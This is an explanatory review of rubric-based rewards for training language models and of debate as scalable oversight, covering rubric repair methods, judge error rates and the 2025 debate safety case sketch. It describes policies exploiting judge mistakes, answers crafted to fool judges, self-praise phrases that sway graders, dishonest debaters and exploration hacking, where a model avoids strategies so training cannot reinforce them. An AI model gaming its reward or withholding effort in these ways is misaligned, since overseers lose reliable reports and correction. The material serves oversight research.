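$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\sum_{j\ \text{missing}}|w_j|.$$

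The square root depends on the policy, not on which criteria are missing. If the fever rubric lacks a 5-point criterion for doses and a 3-point criterion for the order of the advice, the sum is 8, and adding the dose criterion lowers it to 3. This lowers the limit on the error but not necessarily the error itself, because the effects of two missing criteria can partly cancel. No one can compute the sum in practice, because it includes criteria that nobody has named. The result also assumes that quality is a sum, which fails when advice on fluids helps one parent and misleads another.

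Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general and 1,864 expert prompts with rubrics written by people. Adding new criteria during training improved results by up to 8% over the original rubrics alone. They tested on public benchmarks and on held-out prompts whose rubrics contained no new criteria. One benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, has an answer key, and two others compare whole answers, so the evidence of improvement did not come only from rubric scores. On the held-out prompts, training with the added criteria also did better than training with a reward based on a single overall rating.

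The new criteria last for one update. When the same prompt is used again, the procedure starts from the original rubric and has to find any remaining fault again. If the control model has the same fault, comparing the two models' answers may not reveal it. This is most likely when the control is the policy from one step earlier, although using that control performed about as well as using the untrained policy.

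### Rewording criteria during training

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) keep their revisions but allow them only to clarify wording, not to add requirements. They are concerned about judges giving credit for content that an answer doesn't contain. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the judges gave credit in 93% and 95% of cases, so removing the required content made a surprisingly small difference.

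In MetaRubric, the judge scores each criterion three times, for whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. After each training stage, the method gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, and a model proposes a clearer wording for an ambiguous criterion. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location." The method adopts the new wording only if it makes the judge agree more with a reference panel on held-out answers and a separate review finds the requirement unchanged.

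PubMedQA is a set of yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical abstracts. It has an answer key, so answers can be scored without a rubric. The table shows accuracy on these questions. GRPO is the group relative policy optimization described earlier, used here with a fixed rubric.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-e2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 44.2% | 48.0% |
| GRPO | 72.4% | 70.0% | 51.6% |
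| Best of three other algorithms | 76.6% | 76.6% | 70.8% |
| MetaRubric | 78.4% | 76.8% | 72.0% |

Fan and Yoon emphasize MetaRubric's gains of 6 to 20 points over GRPO. Most of that improvement came from switching to another training algorithm, and MetaRubric leads the best alternative by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, with one run per method. The PubMedQA rubrics also include a criterion for the correct answer, so this test can't show whether the method helps when no answer key exists.

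Another experiment retrained Qwen3-4B from the start on the final, revised rubric, which worked less well than the original. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hard subset, the untrained model scored 8.8, the model retrained on the final rubric 9.0, the model trained on the original rubric with ordinary GRPO 10.6, and the model trained with ongoing revision 13.0. The order was the same on a dental imaging benchmark. If revision had steadily closed gaps, the final rubric should have worked at least as well as the original. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions help because they match the policy's errors at the time. The final rubric emphasizes what the policy got wrong late in training, which may be of little use to a model at the start of training.

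### Hiding part of the rubric

A policy can rely on a shortcut because the same criteria earn points at every step. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random share $f$ of each rubric's criteria at every step, keeping at least three. It grades all answers to the same prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

To see what this changes, let $\delta_k$ be an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus its group's average verdict, and let $u$ be the answer's total lead over the group in points. If the method keeps each criterion independently with probability $1-f$, then

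$$\mathbb{E}[u]=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k,\qquad \operatorname{Var}[u]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2.$$

Suppose two answers each lead their groups by 6 points, one through a single criterion and the other through six criteria worth a point each. With half the criteria hidden, both lead by 3 points on average, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first answer and about 1.2 for the second. The policy therefore gets a less steady signal for behavior that depends on one criterion, which might slow its learning of shortcuts. *Rubric Dropout* presents this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

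The formula also shows that, on average, hiding criteria only rescales the lead, so a quality that no criterion covers still has no weight.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded answers to other prompts on rubrics not used in training. The medical rubrics came from HealthBench and the science rubrics from ResearchQA.

| Field | Criteria hidden | Best score during training | Average score, steps 400–600 |
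|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak when no criteria were hidden and 16.4 points when some were. The peak scores differed much less, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain only 0.3 points in medicine and 2.3 in science from hiding criteria. Hiding 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than hiding none, at least in medicine.

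Randomly hiding criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Hiding similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it improved the average score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across both fields and three model sizes. The method needs no extra calls to a judge. However, its success was measured by rubric scores from a better judge, so it may have reduced only the exploitation of judge errors. Most of the results also come from single runs.

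### Letting a program check the value

Some judge errors disappear if a program makes the comparison. When a criterion has a definite target, such as a number, a time or a position in an image, Yu and colleagues have a language model extract the value from the answer and a program compare it with the target. They withhold the target from the extractor, which might otherwise copy it. They also withhold the image, because the extractor might work out the answer itself and report it as the policy's. In the data they used to train the judge, 61% of the criteria had a program check.

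To test this setup, they constructed 1,000 faulty answers of four kinds and measured how often criteria passed wrongly.

| Faulty answer | With program checks | Without program checks | Target visible to the extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Is irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Is wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Tries to fool the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

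On ordinary answers, all three versions were right about 95% of the time, so an audit of those answers would not have shown that any version was better. Even with program checks, nearly a fifth of the deliberate attacks succeeded. They succeeded more often on criteria with a program check (21.4%) than on the others (13.7%). The two groups contain different criteria, but the result shows that the remaining weakness is in finding the value in the text, which a model still has to do before the program can make its exact comparison.

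The full method's benchmark gains over training on final answers are good evidence from outside the rubric, because most of those benchmarks have known answers. For open-ended advice, programs can check only some of the criteria. A program can confirm that a reply gives 2.5 ml, but not that it puts the urgent advice first, and it can't detect a fault that nobody wrote a check for.

### Penalizing length

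Length is easy to measure and hard to fake, so it is an attractive target for a penalty when a policy learns to add material. Suppose a developer subtracts a point from the fever score for every 500 characters. A paragraph that earns 2 points then raises the score only if it is shorter than 1,000 characters, and a long digression that earns 1 point no longer raises it.

The length penalty also applies to useful text that no criterion rewards. A sentence that warns against adult doses earns nothing under the five-criterion rubric, so deleting it raises the score only when length is penalized. A length penalty can therefore protect conciseness while weakening other qualities missing from the rubric.

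Yu and colleagues instead set a hard length limit and give zero reward to any answer that exceeds it. Extra text within the limit does not lower the reward. Fan and Yoon include concision in a general quality score, which lets a judge distinguish padding from necessary detail but brings back the judge's errors. Neither study tests its length rule separately. The most direct evidence comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, in which a lower length limit made medical answers hardly more appropriate.

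When developers compare finished models, they can correct for length without changing the reward. On AlpacaEval, the correction reversed the order of the two best rubric methods for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Revision with strong answers led RubricArmor 40.0% to 39.6% before the correction and trailed 31.9% to 33.6% after it.

### One criterion for the whole answer

A developer can also add a single holistic criterion, such as "This is a good reply for this parent," to cover everything the list omits. A judge can fail an answer on that criterion for a dangerous dose, a contradiction or a buried referral, even if nobody foresaw the fault. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding a similar criterion helped almost as much as grouping the criteria.

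The holistic criterion's weight is hard to choose. If it adds 5 points to the 15-point fever rubric, a dangerous reply that passes everything else still scores 15/20, or 0.75. A larger weight makes the reward depend mostly on one overall verdict, and developers adopted rubrics partly to avoid such verdicts, which favor long answers and certain styles. Fan and Yoon instead score relevance, coherence and concision, take the lowest score $Q$, and multiply the reward by $(1+Q)/2$. Passing other criteria can't cancel this reduction, but an answer with $Q=0$ still keeps half its reward. They used this factor in all their comparisons, so its contribution is unknown.

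A holistic criterion is also easy for a policy to exploit because its wording is the same for every prompt. Exploiting a criterion about warning signs of meningitis requires learning something specific to a few prompts, but a phrase that makes a judge more favorable to answers in general earns points on every prompt. The self-praise that Rezaei and colleagues describe is such a phrase, and it swayed the judgment of relevance that a holistic criterion relies on.

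Even so, a holistic criterion is useful for checking finished answers. If developers keep it out of the reward and give it to a different judge, the policy isn't directly trained to satisfy it. A growing gap between the rubric score and the holistic verdict would then be reason to stop training or look for missing criteria. But repeatedly choosing models by that verdict would gradually turn it into another optimization target.

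### Whether the failures run out

A new criterion prevents a known failure from earning full marks, but a rubric is jointly sufficient only when no unknown failures remain. The best sign of this so far is that RubricArmor's accuracy levels off after a few rounds and more than half of its searches end early, which Yang and colleagues interpret as convergence.

The attacker, the repairer and the judge of defects are the same model, so the search can also end because that model cannot generate new kinds of attack. A round counts as unsuccessful even if the attacker finds a real defect but the reviewer rejects the repair, so the search can stop with a known gap still open. Three failures are also weak evidence. If attacks were independent and succeeded half the time, three in a row would still fail one time in eight. Concluding with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time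 would take 299 failures in a row, and the conclusion would cover only the kinds of attack that the attacker tries.

A policy in training may find faults that the attacker missed. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the policy wrote 24 answers to each prompt over three passes, 48,000 in all, and could apply what it learned on one prompt to the others. The attacker had at most seven rounds per prompt and kept no memory across prompts.

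The other studies give some reason to expect new failures to replace those a repair removes. MetaRubric's final rubric was worse for retraining than the original, which fits the idea that each version addresses the errors of a particular policy. But its weights had also changed, so the result doesn't show that new failures replaced the old ones. None of these studies reports a direct test. In such a test, developers would train a policy on the repaired rubric, and people who hadn't seen the rubric would look for serious faults in the policy's high-scoring answers. The developers would then repair the rubric again, train a new policy and repeat the search. Failures would seem to be running out if the rate of new kinds of faults fell toward zero over several rounds, and shifting if that rate stayed level while the old faults disappeared.

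The search takes many model calls even when no people are involved. A successful round of RubricArmor takes at least six calls, so seven successful rounds on each of 2,000 prompts would take at least 84,000, although the resulting rubrics can be reused in many training runs. The method of Rezaei and colleagues requires about 81,000 comparisons for three passes over their 3,364 prompts, as well as grading on the additional criteria, and has to start over for each new run. Much of this work goes into looking for faults that a given answer may not have, whereas an opponent who reviews a finished answer has to find only the flaws in that answer.

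## From guarantees on yes-or-no questions to guarantees on long outputs

An opponent who points out flaws helps a judge only if the judge can tell which side is right. Theorists have studied this mostly for questions with two possible answers. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a human judge who answers a two-choice question with the help of two AI debaters, and presents this as the kind of interaction that should work very robustly.

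### Why two answers are easier than many

A judge who must answer a yes-or-no question and trusts none of the available advice can flip a coin, which gives the right answer with probability 1/2 however hard the question is and however clever the adviser. If the judge must instead find the one right output among $N$ possible ones, a random guess succeeds with probability $1/N$. For outputs of 1,000 tokens, $N$ is about $10^{4699}$, so a random guess would almost certainly fail even if trillions of outputs were good.

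The forum post *Open consultancy* applies the 50% argument to an AI expert that may be hostile. The expert picks a side of a binary question, writes a justification and earns a reward for convincing a non-expert. If the wrong side is at least as easy to argue as the right one, the expert can mislead the non-expert every time. Assigning the expert a side at random would give the right answer half the time. But the post adds that someone who knew the arguments were worthless should decide at random and not consult the AI at all.

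This fallback works only if the judge recognizes worthless advice, because a judge who follows bad advice can do worse than a coin toss. Being right half the time can also be dangerous, since a parent who tosses a coin to decide whether to trust each dose a chatbot suggests will accept about half of the harmful ones.

One half matters to theorists mainly because repetition can amplify any reliable improvement on it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require the judge to output yes with probability at least $c$ when the true answer is yes and at most $s$ when it is no, where $c>1/2>s$. If the gap between $c$ and $s$ is constant, the judge can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. If each run is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 101 runs is right about 98% of the time.

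A majority vote works only when multiple runs give the same answer. If a hundred runs each produce a research report, all the reports may be different, in which case each gets one vote and there is no majority.

### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game for training AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two debaters see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides who won. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested for each setting.

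In the mathematical version of the game, a program $H$ replaces the human. It reads the question and the statements and returns one bit, which Alice wants to be 1 and Bob wants to be 0. $H$ must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This judge can settle harder questions when Alice and Bob are allowed to debate for longer.

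| Statements | What decides the answer | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge accepts the question itself | P |
| One, by Alice | Some statement makes the judge accept | NP |
| Two | Alice has a statement that survives every reply by Bob | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number | Alice can answer every reply until the end | PSPACE |

NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. Playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns is an example of a PSPACE problem.

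The theorem states that for every problem in PSPACE, someone can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The proof starts from a known fact about PSPACE. If $L$ is the set of questions whose answer is yes, there is a polynomial-time $H$ with

$$q\in L\iff \exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})=1.$$

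Alice chooses each $x$ that follows "there exists" ($\exists$), and Bob chooses each $x$ that follows "for all" ($\forall$). If the answer is yes, the formula is true, so Alice has a strategy that wins whatever Bob says. If the answer is no, Bob has such a strategy. So when both play optimally, the judge's one bit is the answer to the question.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where she is lying. They repeat this with that half until one number remains.

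| Disputed range | True count | Alice's claim | Her claims for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up at each step and then tests whether 15 is prime. It isn't, so Alice loses. Doubling the range adds only one step, so a dispute about the primes up to $2^{100}$ takes 100 steps, although no one could check all those numbers one by one.

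### What the theorem assumes about the players

The judge's verdict depends on how well Alice and Bob play. Bob caught the lie because he knew which half contained it. If he had disputed the range from 1 to 8, where Alice's count of four is true, she could have defended it honestly and won with a false total. If Bob picked halves at random, he would catch a single lie of this kind one time in 16, and if the count covered primes up to $2^{100}$, he would almost never catch it.

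The judge in the theorem is also easier to rely on than a person, because it makes no mistakes and the theorist chooses it to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues present the complexity results only as analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They use the results to argue that a debate may settle questions the judge couldn't settle alone.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues object that in the original framework Bob, the honest debater, may need an exponential amount of computation to find the false half, and that it is unclear whether a liar has the advantage when both debaters have limited computing power. Their protocols remove this problem for some computations. If solving a problem takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs on the order of $T\log T$ steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults a human only a fixed number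 of times, however long the computation is.

Two competing debaters are useful when the answer depends on human judgment. In classical complexity theory, a single powerful prover can convince a weak verifier of any true answer in PSPACE. That result requires a mathematically precise problem, and it can fail when the computation consults human judgment as a black box, where the verifier can ask for verdicts but can't inspect how people reach them. Competition between debaters makes efficient checking possible again, but they must still be able to write out reasoning that careful people could have judged step by step.

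### Asking for the output bit by bit

All these results concern questions with two possible answers, but an overseer often needs a whole document. A computer stores any document as a string of bits, so the overseer could in principle ask about one bit at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an output of 1,000 tokens takes about 15,600 bits.

Splitting the output this way doesn't improve a blind guess. If it has $K$ bits, there are $N=2^K$ possible outputs, and $K$ coin flips are all right with probability

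$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^K=2^{-K}=\frac1N.$$

Each question now has a 50% fallback, but the chance of getting the whole output right is as tiny as before. Even a judge that errs on one bit in a thousand would get all 15,600 bits right only about once in six million attempts, if the errors are independent.

Splitting helps when the debate on each bit is right more often than a coin flip. Suppose each run gives the right bit 60% of the time, independently of other runs. By a standard bound on majority votes, about 630 runs per bit are enough to keep the chance of any wrong bit in the answer below 5%. A two-page answer would then need roughly ten million debates, which is impractical but far fewer than $2^{15{,}600}$ guesses.

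The questions must also be about the same reply. In the earlier example of the medicine that comes in two strengths, a good reply gives 2.5 ml both times or 5 ml both times. If one bit encodes each mention of the dose, with 0 for 2.5 ml and 1 for 5 ml, then 00 and 11 are good. But if the overseer asks separately what each bit of a good reply could be, a debater can truthfully defend 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Together, these correct answers produce 01, a reply that contradicts itself.

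Computer scientists avoid this by making each question depend on the earlier answers. The overseer asks whether any good reply begins with 0. If the answer is yes, it next asks whether any good reply begins with 00. If every answer is right, the chain ends at a single good reply. This is called a search-to-decision reduction, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention it as the usual way to extend results about yes-or-no questions to problems with longer answers. However, one early mistake can make the whole chain fail, because if no good reply starts with the chosen beginning, later answers can't correct it.

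The reduction also needs a definition of what makes a complete reply good. For 17 × 23, a reply is good if it equals the product. For medical advice, asking whether any good reply begins with certain words already assumes that someone can settle which replies are good. A debater would probably defend a yes by writing out a complete reply. The debate would then be about the quality of that reply, and there would be no need for questions about individual bits.

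### Comparing two proposed outputs

An overseer can also ask which of two outputs is better. This takes one question no matter how long the outputs are, and random guessing gives the right answer half the time.

Under optimal play, comparing two answers is enough to find the best of all possible answers, provided the judge can rank any two correctly. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice opens with anything but the best destination, Bob can name a better one and win. Alice therefore has to open with the best destination, and the judge finds it without seeing a list of all the others.

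The argument requires that Bob can find the better option and wants to propose it. When neither debater proposes a good output, even a perfect judge picks a bad one. If one proposal in a hundred is good and the two proposals are independent, at least one is good in only about 2% of cases. *Open consultancy* also warns that opposing debaters don't necessarily try to beat each other. Training reinforces a winning argument only after a debater has tried it, so two debaters that avoid the same good argument may never learn to use it.

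The judge's preferences must also form a consistent ranking. A judge might prefer report A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is more complete. Whoever answers second can then always win, so the result depends on the order of the answers.

When both proposals are bad, one remedy is to compare each new output with a default that people already trust, such as a hospital's approved leaflet on fever. A judge who compares correctly will never accept anything worse than the leaflet. But this guarantee is only as strong as the default, and a new research question may not have a trusted default.

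### Asking about properties of the output

The criteria in a rubric concern properties of an existing output. Debate could make the judge's verdicts on them more reliable. For example, if the judge passes a list of warning signs even though the criterion also requires explanations, an opponent can point out that the explanations are missing. If every debate worked perfectly, the judge would reach a correct verdict on each criterion.

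Correct verdicts prove that the output has the listed properties, but those properties may not be enough to make it good, and the theorems about debate give no reason to expect that they are. For example, a debater defending the fever reply that advises waiting five days would win every debate about the five original criteria, because the reply meets all of them.

| What the judge answers | Questions for 1,000 tokens | What correct answers establish | What can still go wrong |
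|---|---|---|---|
| Each bit, given the earlier bits | About 15,600 | The text of one good output | The definition of "good" is incomplete |
| Which of two outputs is better | 1 | The better of the two | Both are bad |
| Whether the output has each listed property | Often 5 to 30 | Those properties | The output has a fault that no question covers |

### How errors add up

Even a small error rate per question can be large for a whole output. If a judge answers $K$ questions, each wrongly with probability $\epsilon$ and independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

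$$1-(1-\epsilon)^K\le K\epsilon.$$

The inequality, called the union bound, also holds when errors are not independent. With thirty questions and independent errors at a rate of 1% each, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.99^{30}\approx 26\%$. For that chance to stay within 5% however the errors are related, each question's error rate can be at most 5%/30, or about 0.17%.

| Questions | Chance of at least one error at 1% each | Error rate per question for a 5% total |
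|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 1% |
| 30 | 26% | 0.17% |
| 200 | 87% | 0.025% |
| 15,600 | Nearly 100% | 0.0003% |

Current judges are far from these rates when they grade without a debate. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the medical training runs, disagreed with the panel of frontier models on about 8% of criteria. If these disagreements were independent, all thirty of its verdicts on an output would match the panel's only about one time in twelve.

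If errors tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower than if they were independent. Suppose a judge errs 1% of the time on each of thirty questions, and always on the same outputs. The chance of at least one error in an output is then only 1%, but the judge gets all thirty questions wrong whenever it errs.

How much an error matters depends on how the overseer uses the answers. Suppose the overseer accepts an output only if it passes all thirty criteria. At a 1% error rate, the overseer rejects 26% of the outputs that deserve to pass, but accepts less than 1% of those that violate exactly one criterion. The errors therefore mostly cause good outputs to be rejected, which is reassuring for safety as long as nobody has optimized the outputs to mislead the judge. If the overseer instead builds an output bit by bit from the answers, any error changes the output.

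### Why repetition leaves some errors in place

Repeating a question and taking the majority answer is an easy way to reduce random errors. If a judge errs 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority answer is wrong 2.8% of the time with three attempts and 0.09% with nine. Nine attempts per question would meet the 0.17% target for thirty questions.

The calculation fails if the judge makes the same mistake each time. Suppose the 10% are questions the judge always gets wrong, perhaps because they involve a common medical misconception. The judge then gives the same wrong answer on all nine attempts, and the error rate stays at 10%.

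Repeating a judgment and taking the majority vote can even make a judge less accurate. A judge that is always right on 80% of questions and right only 40% of the time on the rest has an average accuracy of 88% with a single attempt. With a majority vote over 101 attempts, it is still right on the easy questions but wrong on nearly all the others, so its accuracy falls to about 80%. This is why the definition used by Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires the verdict to be better than a coin flip on every question, not just on average.

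Adding more judges helps little if their mistakes overlap as much as frontier models' mistakes do. Debaters, like policies, can also learn during training to exploit the mistakes that remain.

### What the 2025 safety case would guarantee

The most detailed attempt to turn debate into a guarantee for long work is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research for the company that built it. The agent works for a fixed period in a datacenter with no outside connection. For example, it might work for 12 hours and replace one or two weeks of human labor. It then returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacenter.

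The sketch aims to show that the agent makes mistakes in at most a share $\epsilon$ of cases. The developers would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to optimal play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a smaller share $\epsilon'$ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the share below $\epsilon$.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

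The fourth claim is necessary because a bound on the share of mistakes doesn't protect any particular output. If the agent makes 10,000 decisions and $\epsilon$ is 0.1%, about ten can be wrong. Buhl and colleagues assume that each mistake is as harmful as a skilled adversary could make it, and look for a setting where so few mistakes can't add up to a disaster. They call a setting low-stakes if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake, where $\rho$ limits the loss from one decision and $k$ is the delay before the next round of training. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over $T$ steps relative to an aligned system would grow at most in proportion to $\rho k\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per step would shrink over time.

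Advice about a sick baby doesn't meet this condition, because a single wrong dose can do irreversible harm. At an error rate of 0.1%, a chatbot that advised a million parents would mislead about a thousand of them. The sketch also excludes questions that involve value judgments, and whether a reply suits a frightened parent is partly a value judgment.

### The assumptions behind the bound

The second claim requires a debate that doesn't reward lying. The best-known obstacle is the obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time, even if both know it has one. In the original game, a debater who can't identify the flaw loses, so a liar can win by using such arguments. The sketch relies on a newer protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other assigns each subclaim a probability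 instead of having to point out the flaw. The protocol works only on questions that meet a stability condition, under which small changes in these probabilities don't change the final answer. On other questions it gives no answer, which is safe but not useful.

Even a good protocol fails if the debaters hold back. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a model might never use a counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues need evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial rewards this way, but they write that they don't yet know how to get it robustly.

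Human judgments must be good enough too. According to the sketch, random errors should average out over training, so the danger is systematic error, such as a bias that leads people to misjudge certain claims. Tests in mathematics could compare people's judgments with known answers, but good judgment there may not carry over to fields without known answers.

Because no one can directly check most outputs against the truth, the sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure that would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges assess the end of each line of argument. The developers would need to show that debate gives nearly the same results as this procedure and that the procedure is usually right. Buhl and colleagues note that it could be wrong, for example, if an argument uses a term in different senses in two subclaims, since judges who see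 only the ends of the lines could miss the switch. Rubrics have the same weakness when every criterion concerns a single passage and the fault lies in how the passages fit together.

In a forum version of the sketch, UK AISI, the British government institute where it originated, summarizes the claim that debate would provide a reward matching what the developers want if combined with good human input and solutions to exploration hacking and obfuscated arguments. Continued training would then be enough in low-stakes settings. Neither version treats these conditions as met, and both state that a strong argument for safety isn't yet possible on this basis.

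Early evidence from training also leaves the first claim open. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran what they describe as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with language models and reinforcement learning. They report misaligned incentives on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

Developers would also use debates on yes-or-no questions to check the agent's final paper. Buhl and colleagues suggest asking whether the paper contains untrue claims and whether it is informative relative to the original question. The developers would hold $n$ debates and use the paper only if it passed all of them. If the debates were independent and each passed 10% of flawed papers and 90% of sound ones, three debates would pass 0.1% of flawed papers and 73% of sound ones. Adding more debates would not catch a flaw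 that no debater can find.

These questions cover the whole paper, unlike a criterion about a single fact. They can still miss a paper whose claims are all true but subtly misleading, or one that frames its results badly. Debating the agent's individual actions as it prepares the paper reduces this risk somewhat, but Buhl and colleagues expect that catching errors that are harmless individually but harmful together may require other methods.

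## Asking one disputed question about the whole output

A developer can also drop the list of criteria and ask the judge only whether the output has a serious flaw. An opponent, usually another AI system, reads the finished output and names the worst flaw it can find. The AI that wrote the output may reply, and the judge then decides whether the objection is valid.

### Choosing the property after reading the output

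With a rubric, the developer chooses $k$ criteria before the policy writes anything. An opponent reads the output first and then chooses what to criticize. Let $F$ be the set of all objections short enough for the judge to read, and let $J(y,f)$ be 1 if the judge accepts objection $f$ as a serious flaw in output $y$. The two rules for accepting an output are

$$\text{rubric: } c_1(y)=\dots=c_k(y)=1,\qquad \text{opponent: } J(y,f)=0\ \text{ for every } f\in F.$$

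The second rule imposes far more conditions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ possible objections of 50 tokens. The judge has to consider only one, because a skilled opponent raises a successful objection if one exists.

The fever reply that advises waiting five days passes all five criteria because none of them limits the wait. An opponent who reads the reply can point out that mistake, or others that a fever rubric can miss, even if nobody foresaw them.

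| Fault in the reply | What the opponent does | What the judge has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Advises waiting five days | Quotes the advice and says it is dangerous for a baby under three months | How soon such a baby needs a doctor |
| Recommends aspirin | Quotes the advice and names the illness it can cause | Whether aspirin carries that risk for children |
| Gives 2.5 ml in one place and 5 ml in another | Quotes both passages | Whether they concern the same medicine |
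| Puts the urgent advice on page four | Points to the page | Whether a frightened parent would read that far |

The judge only needs to understand the harm that the opponent names, not every way a reply could do harm. Methods that add criteria during training also react to what the policy writes, but they must turn each fault into a criterion before it affects the score.

The judge now has one chance per output to make a mistake instead of thirty, but the opponent can choose a question that the judge will get wrong. Suppose the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each false objection, independently of the others, and the opponent can predict which ones it will accept. With 100 false objections to choose from, the opponent has a $1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$ chance of finding one that succeeds, so the judge could reject a flawless output. Best-of-n selection also exploits a judge's mistakes,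 but in the output's favor.

### Outputs too long for the judge to read

In their original proposal for debate, Irving and colleagues give the example of a request for a 100-page summary of how effective quantitative easing is. Each debater commits to a full answer at the start, and both can then reveal small parts of either answer to the judge, so the judge never has to read all 100 pages. Irving and colleagues add that a debater can warn about a harmful answer while most of it stays hidden, which protects the judge from text that might mislead or manipulate.

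Quotations only work if nobody can fake them. A program can check that a quoted sentence appears on page 60, but it can't check whether the quotation is fair. If the next sentence withdraws the claim, the other debater has to point that out.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes how such a dispute could narrow. One AI system submits a large change to a program, and a second claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes only the step that calls a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second then says the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

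Narrowing the dispute saves the judge time, but the verdict on the whole change then depends on whether the version number is enough to decide it. If the function has a second fault that the opponent didn't raise, the judge won't hear about it.

### What the judge has to recognize

An opponent's objection is useless if the judge can't tell a real flaw from an invented one. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes tests of whether judges can do this, run with people at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Two debaters who understood a tricky physics problem argued before a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

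Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak part of the argument. Some dishonest arguments contained only true claims but divided up the problem in a misleading way.

Barnes and colleagues therefore made the debates more structured. A debater attaches an objection to a claim, and the judge decides whether the claim with the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. If the debaters disagree about an objection, they debate it in the next round, and this continues until the dispute is narrow. For a long output, this test needs a threshold, because almost any report becomes slightly more accurate with a correction attached. The judge therefore has to decide whether the correction matters.

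Ambiguous wording was the next obstacle. Suppose the fever reply says, "Give the usual dose every six hours." If the opponent objects that the usual adult dose would poison a baby, the author can say it meant the baby's dose. If the opponent objects that the reply never gives the baby's dose, the author can say it meant the dose on the packet. Each defense answers one objection, but the two conflict, and a judge with little time may not notice.

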